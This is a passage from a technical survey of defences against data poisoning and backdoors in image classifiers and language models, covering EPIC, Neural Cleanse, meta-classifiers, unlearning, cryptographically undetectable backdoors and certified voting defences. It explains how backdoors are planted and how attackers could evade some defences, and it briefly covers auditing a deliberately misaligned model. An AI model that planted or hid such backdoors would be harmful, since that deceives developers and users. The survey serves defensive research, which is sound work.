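Simulating gradient matching also protected the network against the other attacks, so the defender may not need to know which attack to expect. The defence appears to change how the network represents the poison. In an undefended network, poisoned images clustered around the target and caused the network to assign it to their class. In a defended network, they no longer surrounded the target, and those that came close were classified as the target's true class despite their labels.

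Some of this protection lasts when another developer reuses the network. Geiping and colleagues trained a network with the defence, then retrained its last layer on poisoned data without it. The Bullseye Polytope attack, which places poisoned images around the target in the network's representations, succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 100% for a network trained without the defence.

The protection depends on simulating a lot of poison. In the test that retrained only the last layer, the Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded 90% of the time when a quarter of each batch acted as poison, 70% with half and 10% with three quarters. Using three quarters reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 88.6% and increased training time from 8 minutes to 40. Activation clustering and spectral signatures stopped the attack completely in the same test, with less loss of accuracy and in under ten minutes, although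 the researchers gave the filters the exact number of poisoned images.

Visible triggers were harder to simulate than faint changes. Searching for the most damaging patch during training increased training time from 17 minutes to about six hours, and the backdoor triggered by the Firefox logo still worked 79.9% of the time. Training with patches of random noise lowered the success rate to 29.8% for a noisy checkerboard trigger but only to 66.1% for the logo. Using patches cut from other training images, which is the same as CutMix, worked best. It lowered the success rate to about 26% for both triggers and added no training time.

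### Dropping isolated examples during training

Simulating poison takes a lot of computation, so Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, looked for a less demanding way to disrupt targeted attacks. They found that an attack may depend on only a small part of its poison. When a network was trained from scratch with 500 images poisoned by gradient matching, about 8% of those images were enough for the attack to succeed, and it failed without them. When only the last layer was retrained, the share was around 90%, because poison can imitate the target's effect on one layer more easily than on a whole network.

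These effective poisons stood out because their gradients were unlike any others in their class. Each poison starts as a different image, which the attacker alters to imitate the target, so it moves away from its own class without moving close to the other poisons. The effective poisons were not the examples with the highest loss or the lowest confidence, and dropping examples on either basis removed many clean images and missed much of the poison.

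Yang and colleagues' method, EPIC, removes such examples as training proceeds:

1. Train on all the data for 10 to 30 passes.
2. In each class, choose a set of representative examples whose gradients are as close as possible to those of the others. Across all classes, the representatives make up 10% to 30% of the data.
3. Assign each remaining example to the representative with the most similar gradient.
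4. Drop every representative to which no other example belongs.
5. Train for a few more passes, then repeat from step 2.

Suppose five examples in a class have gradients of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, and the defender chooses two as representatives. One will have a gradient of 2 or 3, and the other a gradient of 20. No other example is grouped with the second representative, so the method drops it.

Yang and colleagues compared EPIC with other defences on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. They used the gradient-matching attack, with fainter changes to the images than in the earlier tests, and trained for 40 passes over the data.

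| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 92.5% | 15 min |
| Spectral signatures | 17% | 90.1% | 40 min |
| Activation clustering | 9% | 84.2% | 31 min |
| Differentially private training | 2% | 70.3% | 16 min |
| Simulated poison, 25% of each batch | 4% | 91.5% | 1 h 53 min |
| Simulated poison, 75% of each batch | 0% | 88.0% | 2 h 26 min |
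| EPIC, 10% representatives | 2.7% | 90.9% | 22 min |
| EPIC, 30% representatives | 1.0% | 87.0% | 17 min |

EPIC protected about as well as simulated poison did, in a fraction of the time. The time saved matters because longer training makes the attack stronger. After 200 passes, a more usual length, the attack succeeded 45% of the time without a defence and 2.3% of the time against EPIC with 10% representatives. But accuracy fell from 95.0% to 92.5%, probably because some of the isolated examples that EPIC drops are unusual but genuine.

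An attacker could evade this method by making the effective poisons resemble each other. If the class in the example also contained a poisoned example with a gradient of 21, the method would group it with the one at 20 and keep both. Koh and colleagues defeated nearest-neighbour filters in much the same way. Yang and colleagues expect this to be harder in a neural network, because the gradients would have to stay similar throughout training, but they did not test such an attack. Sever relies on nearly the opposite assumption, that the gradients of harmful examples vary together in one direction, so combining the two ideas might make evasion harder.

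EPIC was also less effective against Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack whose poisoned images show no visible trigger. It cut the attack's success rate from 78.5% to 11.6%, but also lowered the model's accuracy from 94.4% to 88.3%.

Several of the methods above almost stopped gradient matching, which is a clean-label attack. Anti-backdoor learning reduced the success rate of two clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10 from over 99% to 0.1% or less. Wang and Luan's conclusion that most training-time defences remain largely ineffective against clean-label or stealthy backdoor attacks is therefore too harsh on these methods. The stronger objection is that most of this evidence comes from small images and from attacks that were not designed to counter the defence.

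### Language models

Developers who fine-tune language models face the same problem on a larger scale, and researchers have carried over some of these methods more fully than others. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, protect a model during instruction tuning, the stage that teaches it to follow requests. As in training against simulated poison, the defender adds poison deliberately, but here the model first learns the planted behaviour and then unlearns it:

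1. Choose four made-up triggers, such as "mn" and "bb", and pair each with a string of random words.
2. Put each trigger and its random words into 1% of the training examples, then train on the whole set, including whatever the attacker has added.
3. Take 128 examples that a person has checked and add the defender's triggers to copies of them.
4. Continue training on these, rewarding the model for giving the correct answer when a trigger is present and penalising the random words.

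The loss in the last step is

loss on clean examples − λ · log σ(P(correct answer) / P(random words))

Both probabilities are for a prompt that contains one of the defender's triggers, σ is the logistic function, and λ is 0.1. Kim and Lee theorise that the model learns to represent the defender's and the attacker's triggers similarly, so unlearning the known triggers also disables the unknown ones.

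They tested this defence on Llama2-7B and Qwen3-8B, both small models by 2026 standards. The attacker poisoned 20% of 52,000 training examples to make the model answer rudely. The trigger was a rare word, a fixed sentence, a type of sentence structure or the style of text rewritten by GPT-4o. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 84% to 96% of the time on Llama2-7B and 49% to 88% on Qwen3-8B. With the defence, none succeeded more than 0.9% of the time. Further training on the 128 clean examples alone worked well only against the rewritten-style trigger. On Llama2-7B, the other three attacks still succeeded 80% to 95% of the time.

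The defence reduced answer quality more noticeably in the better model, Qwen3-8B. Trained on clean data, it answered 90.4% of test instructions acceptably, as judged by GPT-4o. After poisoning and the defence, it answered 77% to 81% acceptably, one to six percentage points lower than after poisoning alone. These attacks used far more poison than the few hundred examples that can be enough to plant a backdoor, and a model may link a rare trigger less closely to the ones the defender planted. Because the method works on triggers, it offers no obvious protection against poison that changes a model's opinions on every input, as the poison in *Phantom Transfer* did.

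Other methods adapt the idea of isolating poison and unlearning it. *Backdoor Token Unlearning* (2025) trains only a language model's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word, to find words whose numbers become abnormal, then suppresses those words' effect during training. The method defended against four attacks and did better than nine other defences, but whether it works on more advanced large language models is unknown. *DUP* (2025) applies a similar idea to a model that already has a backdoor. It adds a small set of parameters and trains them to make the model's predictions on detected poison differ from the original model's, while keeping its answers on clean examples correct.

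Differential privacy has been applied to large language models, but there is less evidence about how well it protects them against poisoning. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) examined it as a defence against attempts to extract or identify training data, which provides little evidence of its effect on a backdoor. For text, the closest counterpart to image augmentation is paraphrasing, which weakened the *Phantom Transfer* attack in most cases without stopping it. Yang and colleagues tested EPIC only on image classifiers.

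Pretraining would be harder to protect in these ways than fine-tuning. Anti-backdoor learning ranks examples after 20 passes through the data, and EPIC starts dropping them after at least 10, whereas developers usually train a large language model on most of its text only once or a few times. The network would train on many poisoned documents for the last time before the defender had any record of how it learned them. Simulating poison avoids this problem because it works on each batch separately, but it made training five to ten times slower in the image tests, and few developers could afford that for a large model.

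## Inspecting and repairing a trained neural network

A developer who downloads a trained network usually gets its parameters but not its training data, so they can no longer filter the data or change the training. They can still test the network for a backdoor and try to repair it, often using a small set of trusted, clean data.

### Reconstructing the trigger

An attacker without a backdoor would normally have to change much of a photograph to make a network read any stop sign as a speed-limit sign. A backdoor provides a shortcut, since one small sticker works on every photograph. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, turned this difference into a test:

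1. Choose a class and search for the smallest patch that makes the network put almost every clean image into that class.
2. Do the same for every other class.
3. Flag any class whose patch is abnormally small.

A patch consists of a pattern Δ, which holds the colours, and a mask m, which gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1. Adding the patch to an image x produces

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the original pixel. Where it is 0, the pixel stays the same. For each class t, the defender solves

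minimise over m and Δ: average over clean images of loss(model(x′), t) + λ · |m|

Here |m| is the sum of the mask values, which measures the patch's size. The program adjusts the weight λ during the search so that the patch works on more than 99% of the images.

The outlier test relies on the median absolute deviation (MAD), the measure that ANTIDOTE uses for network traffic:

anomaly index = |patch size − median patch size| / (1.4826 · MAD)

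The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the values follow a bell curve. The defender flags a class if its patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. Suppose the patches for five classes of traffic sign have sizes of 16, 80, 90, 100 and 110. The median is 90 and the MAD is 10, so the smallest patch has an index of 74/14.8 = 5.0 and the defender flags its class.

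Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks and a clean version of each. The index was above 3 for every backdoored network and below 2 for every clean one. The table compares the attackers' triggers with the patches the search found.

| Network | Size of real trigger | Size of reconstructed patch |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 25 | 22.8 |
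| Faces (PubFig) | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the first four networks, which the researchers had backdoored by poisoning the training data, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the same place as the real one. In the last two, where earlier researchers had designed the trigger around particular neurons, the reconstruction appeared elsewhere and looked different, but it still set off the backdoor. Real and reconstructed triggers also had similar effects inside the networks. In the traffic-sign network, the neurons most involved in the backdoor had an average activation of 43 on clean images, 270 with the reconstructed trigger and 304 with the real one. A defender may therefore be able to repair a network without knowing exactly what the attacker's trigger looked like.

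The test was less precise at identifying which classes the attacker had targeted. In the YouTube Face network, which recognises 1,283 people, the test flagged the right class and 23 others. The search took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283, and could take up to 17 days for the largest networks. Stopping most of the searches early cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3.

### When trigger reconstruction fails

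The search assumes that the trigger is a small, fixed pattern. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues point out that such methods miss triggers that change the style of a whole image, since no single patch can reproduce them.

The outlier test also assumes that the attacker has targeted only a few of many classes. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger shifts every class to another one, so no class stands out. A digit classifier, for example, labels a triggered 3 as a 4 and a triggered 4 as a 5. The test also cannot flag either class in a two-class network, such as a malware detector. The two patch sizes are equally far from their median, so the MAD equals that distance and the index is always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67.

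Even with ten classes, the index can rank a clean network as more suspicious than a backdoored one. In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the highest index was 0.81 for a network with a hidden trigger and 1.32 for a clean one. The search can also find patches that no attacker planted. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows a reconstructed patch for CIFAR-10 that resembles an aeroplane and so makes the network predict "airplane". Khaddaj and colleagues illustrated the same difficulty with tennis balls. *Pick your Poison* adds that the search can get stuck in a local minimum and miss even the simple patches it was designed to find.

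### Training a classifier to judge networks

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, did not try to specify what a backdoor looks like. They trained a second network, a meta-classifier, to recognise backdoored networks from examples. Their method, MNTD, works as follows:

1. Train many clean networks, called shadow models, on a small clean data set, starting each from different random parameters.
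2. Train many more on poisoned copies of that data, choosing the trigger and other details of each attack at random.
3. Send every shadow model the same ten queries and join its outputs into one list. If there are ten classes, the list has 100 numbers.
4. Train the meta-classifier to tell the lists of clean and backdoored models apart, and adjust the queries at the same time so that they reveal as much as possible.
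5. Send the final queries to the suspect network and classify its list.

The method needs thousands of shadow models because each one gives the meta-classifier just one training example. Clean networks differ from each other because they start from different random parameters, and backdoored ones also differ in their triggers and target classes. With only a few dozen of each, the meta-classifier could easily treat a chance difference as a sign of a backdoor. Each shadow model can be fairly poor. The researchers trained theirs on only 2% as much data as the suspect network's trainer used. Training thousands of shadow models is feasible for small image classifiers but not for large language models.

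Once trained, the meta-classifier takes only ten queries to use. Even a customer without access to the parameters could use it if the service returns a probability for each class. It can also handle large triggers, all-to-all attacks and networks with two classes, which Neural Cleanse cannot.

MNTD had an average AUC of 97% on image, speech, text and tabular tasks. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An attacker who knows the meta-classifier's parameters could train a network to fool it. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues proposed setting some of its parameters at random when the defender runs the test, then retraining the rest. This kept the AUC at about 90% against such attackers.

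A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose a website hosts 10,000 models, ten of them backdoored, and its detector catches 90% of backdoored models but wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. The detector would flag nine backdoored models and 999 clean ones.

### Pruning and fine-tuning

A defender who suspects a backdoor but cannot replace the network can try to repair it. Fine-pruning combines two simple repairs:

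1. Run the clean set through the network and record how active each neuron is in one of the last layers.
2. Delete the least active neurons, one after another, until accuracy on clean data starts to fall.
3. Fine-tune the remaining network on the clean set.

Pruning and fine-tuning can make up for each other's weaknesses. A neuron that responds only to the trigger is inactive on clean inputs, so in most networks its parameters have a gradient of zero on those inputs. Fine-tuning on clean data therefore cannot change them, but pruning can remove the neuron. An attacker can avoid pruning by building the backdoor from neurons that the network also uses for ordinary inputs. Those neurons have non-zero gradients on clean data, so fine-tuning may change them.

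When Wang and colleagues applied fine-pruning to a traffic-sign network, its accuracy fell quickly. They measured activations and found that the neurons involved in the backdoor were also active on clean images, so the method may have deleted useful neurons first.

A reconstructed trigger allows a more precise repair. The defender can delete the neurons whose activation rises most when the patch is present, or add the patch to clean images and fine-tune the network to label them correctly. The defender can also filter inputs by rejecting any image that activates the same neurons unusually strongly. All three methods depend on the reconstructed patch activating the same neurons as the attacker's trigger.

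Fine-tuning alone has a poor record against backdoors, as Kim and Lee's tests on Llama2-7B showed.

### Unlearning known poison

Sometimes a developer identifies poisoned examples after training, perhaps because an investigation traces them to one contributor. Retraining without those examples removes their influence but may cost too much. Machine unlearning methods are meant to achieve a similar result by updating the existing model. Researchers developed many of these methods so that companies could comply with requests to delete personal data.

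In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and on GPT-2, a small language model they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned examples, the best possible starting point, and allowed it up to 10% of the computation of the original training.

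The table shows the image classifier's accuracy after an availability attack and ten passes of unlearning.

| Repair | 1.5% poison | 2% poison | 2.5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 77.2% | 69.6% |
| Fine-tune on the remaining clean data | 87.7% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which uses the old model as a teacher | 85.5% | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Fine-tune only the last layers | 71.2% | 72.7% | 63.8% |
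| Retrain only the last layers from scratch | 49.9% | 50.7% | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the poison | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Retrain the whole network without the poison | 89.2% | 89.2% | 89.2% |

Three of the repairs did more harm than the attack. Changing only the last layers probably failed because the poison had also affected the earlier ones. Gradient ascent reduced the network to guessing among the ten classes, as did NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent on the poison with ordinary training on the rest of the data. The last stage of anti-backdoor learning is much like NegGrad+ and works well, but it targets backdoors and runs for 80 passes instead of ten.

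The simplest method, fine-tuning on the remaining clean data, recovered most of the lost accuracy. SCRUB did almost as well, so Pawelczyk and colleagues' claim that it completely fails against this attack seems too strong.

Targeted attacks and backdoors were harder to undo. With 1.5% of the data poisoned, no method matched retraining in both accuracy and removal of the attack. Fine-tuning kept the image classifier accurate but usually left the target misclassified. Gradient ascent weakened the targeted attack on the image classifier but did not help GPT-2 in the same way. A defender cannot assume that a method that worked on one model or attack will work on another.

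#### Testing whether any influence remains

The researchers also designed a harmless kind of poison to measure what unlearning leaves behind. They added random noise ξ, with standard deviation s, to some training images and kept a record of it. The noise barely affected accuracy, but training on it left a trace in the parameters. To look for that trace, they calculated the gradient g of the model's loss with respect to each original image and compared it with the noise:

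I = (g · ξ) / (s · ‖g‖)

If the model was never trained on the noise, I averages zero over many images. A clearly positive average means the model still depends on the noise.

None of the eight methods removed the trace completely. Most still passed the usual test for unlearning, which checks whether a model's loss reveals that an example was in its training data. A developer relying on that test could wrongly conclude that the poison's influence was gone. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) found that unlearning can leave detectable traces even when all the training data is clean.

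#### Why unlearning fails

One of two explanations Pawelczyk and colleagues propose is that poisoned examples move a model's parameters much further than the same number of random clean examples would, so reversing the change takes more computation than the budget allowed.

The other explanation is that poison moves the parameters in directions that clean examples hardly affect. Suppose a model has two parameters, and clean data produces gradients only for the first. If poison has moved the second from 0 to 5, fine-tuning on clean data will leave it at 5 however long it continues. For the same reason, fine-tuning on clean data does not change neurons that respond only to a trigger. The researchers' evidence for both explanations comes from linear models trained on a network's representations, so it is only suggestive for networks trained as a whole.

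Deletion requests can also be part of an attack. In *Hidden Poison*, Di, Douglas and colleagues describe an attacker who submits poisoned examples along with others that cancel out their effect. The model behaves normally until the attacker asks the developer to delete the second group. Retraining from scratch would not help, because the poisoned examples remain in the data. Developers may therefore need to test the model again after honouring a deletion request.

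### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors may be impossible to detect by any practical method. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a network to assess loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved with a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested.

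In one of their constructions, the company adds a check for a digital signature to the network, and only the company has the secret key needed to sign. If certain digits of the application form a valid signature of the rest, the network gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it gives the original network's answer. If the signature scheme is secure, the bank could send the network applications for years without finding one on which the two networks differ. Even someone who has seen applications with valid signatures cannot make a new application with a valid signature. But a bank that examined the network's parameters might notice the signature check.

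Another construction hides the backdoor even from a bank that has the parameters and the training data. It applies to models that compute many random features of the input and learn only how to combine them. The company follows the normal training procedure but replaces the random numbers with ones that look random but contain a secret pattern. Telling these from truly random numbers would require solving certain lattice problems, which cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can do. A similar construction for simple neural networks depends on the difficulty of the planted clique problem, which is to find a hidden group of fully connected points in a random graph.

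These cryptographic assumptions are unproven, though many security systems depend on similar ones. If they hold, no efficient detector can find every backdoor. That result does not extend to every kind of network, because the stronger form of undetectability applies only to the simple models above. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether it is also possible for deep networks trained in the popular ways.

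The attacking company in these constructions also controls more than the training data, since it builds part of the network or chooses the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that poisoning alone could produce an undetectable backdoor, because spectral signatures had detected such attacks.

#### What poisoned labels cannot hide

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related limit on attackers who can only poison data. A backdoor needs a rule for deciding which inputs contain the trigger. If that rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, the attacker's training run must learn it from those labels. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could repeat the run and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

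Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers that depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the key was a single secret position in the text, but both stayed at chance when the key made the rule as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem.

The proof assumes that the defender has the model's parameters and enough examples labelled by whether they contain the trigger. In practice, these examples would come from deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour or from investigating an attack that had already happened. The proof doesn't cover clean-label poison whose inputs the attacker has optimised. It concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor.

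#### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to make it harmless. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed adding random noise to each input, which can disrupt a trigger if the noise is larger than the attacker's change. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that survives it, and too much noise makes the model useless.

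*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a different defence, which relies on a known regularity in the correct answers. Suppose the correct answer is always the input multiplied by the same unknown number. A model has learned to multiply by 3, but a backdoor makes it give a false answer for 7. A user who needs the answer for 7 picks a random number, say 20, and asks the model about 27 and 20 instead. It returns 81 and 60, and the difference, 21, is the correct answer for 7. Neither query is likely to activate the backdoor, because each one looks random.

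This works without access to the parameters and even against an undetectable backdoor. But it depends on the regularity in the correct answers, which most real tasks lack. For example, subtracting one photograph from another does not reveal whether either shows a stop sign.

### Inspecting language models

Searching for a trigger is harder in text than in images because words, unlike pixel colours, cannot be changed gradually. A language model also has no short list of classes to check. Some recent methods therefore look for planted behaviour in the model's parameters or activations.

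In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original model. They did this for models with planted backdoors and other hidden behaviours, and used the differences to build auditing methods that identify the behaviour from the parameters alone. These methods suit a developer who downloads a fine-tuned version of a public model. They would be less useful against poison in the pretraining data, because the original model would have the backdoor too.

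Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about computer security. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Similarly, a model that no longer shows a planted behaviour in tests may still be able to produce it. DUP, the unlearning method for backdoored language models, could have this weakness because it adds parameters to the model rather than rebuilding it.

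Activations show what a model is computing as it processes an input, but they are long lists of numbers that are hard to interpret. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from those descriptions. Training for better reconstruction makes the descriptions more informative, but it does not directly reward them for being true. Automated auditors investigated a deliberately misaligned model more successfully with this tool than without it, sometimes even without access to the model's training data. This does not show that an audit would find a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the auditor's tests.

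Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritises tools of this kind. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), one reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so their output may reveal less about why they behave as they do. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but in December 2026 the team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

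## Guarantees against every attack of limited size

Most of the defences described so far were tested only against particular attacks, so a new attack may still get through. A certificate rules this out for every attack up to a stated size. It usually guarantees that the trained model will give one particular input the same label, whichever training examples the attacker adds or removes, as long as there are at most ρ of them. By contrast, Steinhardt and colleagues' bound for filtered data covers only the average loss over all inputs, and the differential-privacy guarantee limits only how likely each outcome is.

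A certified prediction can still be wrong. A classifier that labels every photograph a stop sign ignores its training data, so all its predictions are certified against any amount of poison. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certificate against attacks of a given size.

The defender can calculate certificates from data that already contains poison. If the training set holds at most ρ poisoned examples, deleting them counts as at most ρ changes, so a model trained on the clean remainder would have given the same label. But the defender has to judge how many examples an attacker could have poisoned, and the certificate offers no protection if the attacker poisoned more than ρ.

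Certificates can also cover backdoors. The defender calculates a certificate for a photograph of a stop sign with the sticker on it, and the certificate shows that the poison did not change the model's answer to that photograph. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this helps only if the sticker would not fool a model trained on clean data.

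### Voting among separately trained models

The oldest voting defence is bagging, a vote among classifiers trained on different random samples of the data. Biggio, Corona and colleagues proposed it against poisoning in 2011. In standard bagging, each sample is as large as the training set and can include the same example more than once. Any one example then appears in about 63% of the samples, so a single poisoned example can influence most of the classifiers. With smaller samples, it influences fewer of them. If 10 of 50,000 images are poisoned and each sample has 1,000 images, about 82% of the samples contain no poisoned images.

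Bagging began as a defence without proofs. Later researchers derived certificates for it, but these hold only with high probability, because the defender has to estimate the vote from a limited number of random samples. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, removed the randomness by splitting the training set into parts that do not overlap:

1. Calculate a number from each example, such as the sum of an image's pixel values. Divide it by k and use the remainder to assign the example to one of k parts.
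2. Train one model on each part, with the examples in a fixed order and a fixed random seed.
3. Show a new input to all k models and return the most common label. If two labels tie, return the one that comes first in a fixed list.

The assignment in step 1 depends only on the example itself. If the defender assigned examples to parts by their position in the file, an attacker who inserted one at the top would shift all the others and could change every part.

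Suppose 50 models vote on a photograph, 33 for "stop sign" and 17 for "speed limit". Adding or removing one training example changes one part and therefore one model. At worst, that model switches from "stop sign" to "speed limit", which cuts the lead of 16 by two. After eight such changes the vote is 25 to 25. If "stop sign" comes first in the list, it wins the tie, and the certificate covers eight changes. If "speed limit" comes first, the eighth change alters the result, so the certificate covers only seven. In general,

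ρ = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With more than two classes, the defender does this calculation for every rival label and takes the smallest result.

Altering an example counts as two changes, because it removes the old version and adds a new one that may belong to a different part of the training data. A certificate for eight changes therefore covers only four altered examples.

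The table shows Levine and Feizi's results for neural networks. The last column gives the largest number of added or removed examples at which certified accuracy was still 50%.

| Data set | Training examples | Models | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
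| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

The main drawback of the guarantee is lost accuracy. With 50 parts, each CIFAR-10 model trains on about 1,000 images, and the vote is right 70% of the time. Ordinary networks trained on all 50,000 images scored about 92% in the augmentation tests described earlier, although they had a different design. Larger certificates require more models, since k models can never cover more than k/2 changes. But each model then learns from less data, and on CIFAR-10 this made the median certificate smaller.

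The figures are slightly pessimistic because they allow for different poison against each test image, while a real attacker has to use one poisoned training set against all of them. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, measured the difference for a single added or removed example. On CIFAR-10 with 50 models, the vote had a certified accuracy of 67.9% when the attacker could choose a different change for each image and 68.8% when the attacker had to use the same change for all of them.

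The method scales poorly to language models. A certificate against the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' attack would require at least 500 models, each trained on about a five-hundredth of the text, to all give the same output.

#### Labels only

The loss of accuracy nearly disappears if the attacker can change labels but not images. The defender can then use every image, without its label, to train one shared network that turns images into representations. Only the small classifiers on top of it learn from labels, and each uses the labels in its own part. Levine and Feizi's vote among 1,000 such classifiers was 89.0% accurate on CIFAR-10, and half of the test images had correct predictions that 392 flipped labels could not change. Ordinary partition voting with the same number of parts was 44.5% accurate.

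A flipped label also counts as only one change here, because the defender assigns each image to a part without looking at its label. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who can add images or alter pixels, since one poisoned image could affect the shared network and therefore every voter.

#### Finite aggregation

Wang and colleagues improved the certificate by letting the models' training sets overlap. Their method, finite aggregation, splits the data into kd small parts and copies each part into d of kd training sets. Each model still trains on about 1/k of the data, and each example is still in the training sets of 1/k of the models.

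The gain comes from a less pessimistic count of the damage. Suppose k is 50 and d is 4, giving 200 models, with each example reaching four of them. If three of those four vote for the winner and one already votes for the runner-up, an attacker who changes the example can switch at most three votes, cutting the lead by six votes out of 200. Ordinary partition voting would have to allow for a loss of two votes out of 50, equivalent to eight out of 200. To certify a prediction against ten changes, the defender adds up the damage from the ten most harmful parts.

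With k = 50 and d = 32, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 against ten changes to the training data rose from 46.4% to 50.3%, and accuracy without an attack stayed at about 70%. This required 1,600 models instead of 50. The largest gain in the tests was 4.8 percentage points, on traffic signs.

Better ways of voting may add little more protection. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction requires n clean examples, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If a task requires 1,000 clean examples, for instance, a training set of 50,000 could tolerate only tens of poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, partition voting and finite aggregation are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided they use the most data-efficient learner. A defender would then gain more from a learner that needs fewer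 examples, which is how the shared network helps in the labels-only version.

### Randomised smoothing against flipped labels

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) also bases its certificate on a vote, but the defender does not have to train the classifiers that vote. Suppose there were one classifier for every possible pattern of flips in the training labels, and each vote were weighted by the probability of that pattern when every label is flipped at random with probability q. Because the vote already includes random flips, a few more by an attacker have little effect on it. If a share p of the weighted vote agrees on an input, the majority cannot change when the attacker flips at most log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) · log(q/(1 − q))) labels, which gives four flips for p = 0.99 and q = 0.3. The method uses a least-squares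 linear classifier, whose output is a weighted sum of the training labels, so a formula can give a lower limit for p without any of the classifiers being trained. On Dogfish, which has 1,800 training images, 23 flips were enough to change more than 99% of an undefended classifier's predictions, while the smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% against the same number. The method needs features that the attacker has not influenced, and on CIFAR-10 it was weaker than voting among trained classifiers, with its certified accuracy falling to 50% at 175 flips.

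### Nearest neighbours

Voting works with any learner because the proof doesn't depend on what happens inside each model. Other certificates depend on how poison affects a specific learner. This effect is easiest to trace for a nearest-neighbour rule because it has no training stage. The rule labels an input by a vote among the k most similar training examples. One poisoned example can at worst replace a neighbour that voted for the winning label with one that votes for the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two.

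*Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a certificate. If 50 neighbours vote 33 to 17, the certificate covers seven or eight poisoned examples, depending on the tie rule, the same as for the 50 models. But altering an example counts as one change instead of two, because the data is not divided into parts and the old and new versions cannot fall into different ones. This also avoids the loss of accuracy from smaller training sets.

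On MNIST with 1,000 poisoned examples, a variant that counts all neighbours within a fixed distance had a certified accuracy 22.9 percentage points above bagging and 40.8 above partition voting. Part of the lead came from certifying test images in groups, which added 15.1 points. For example, an attacker with three poisoned examples may be able to change either of two predictions but not both, in which case the defender can count one of them as safe.

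When Jia and colleagues compared images using representations from CLIP, a pretrained network, instead of raw pixels, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned examples rose by 43.0 points. The certificate then depends on CLIP being free of poison, and the vote provides no way to check this.

### Decision trees

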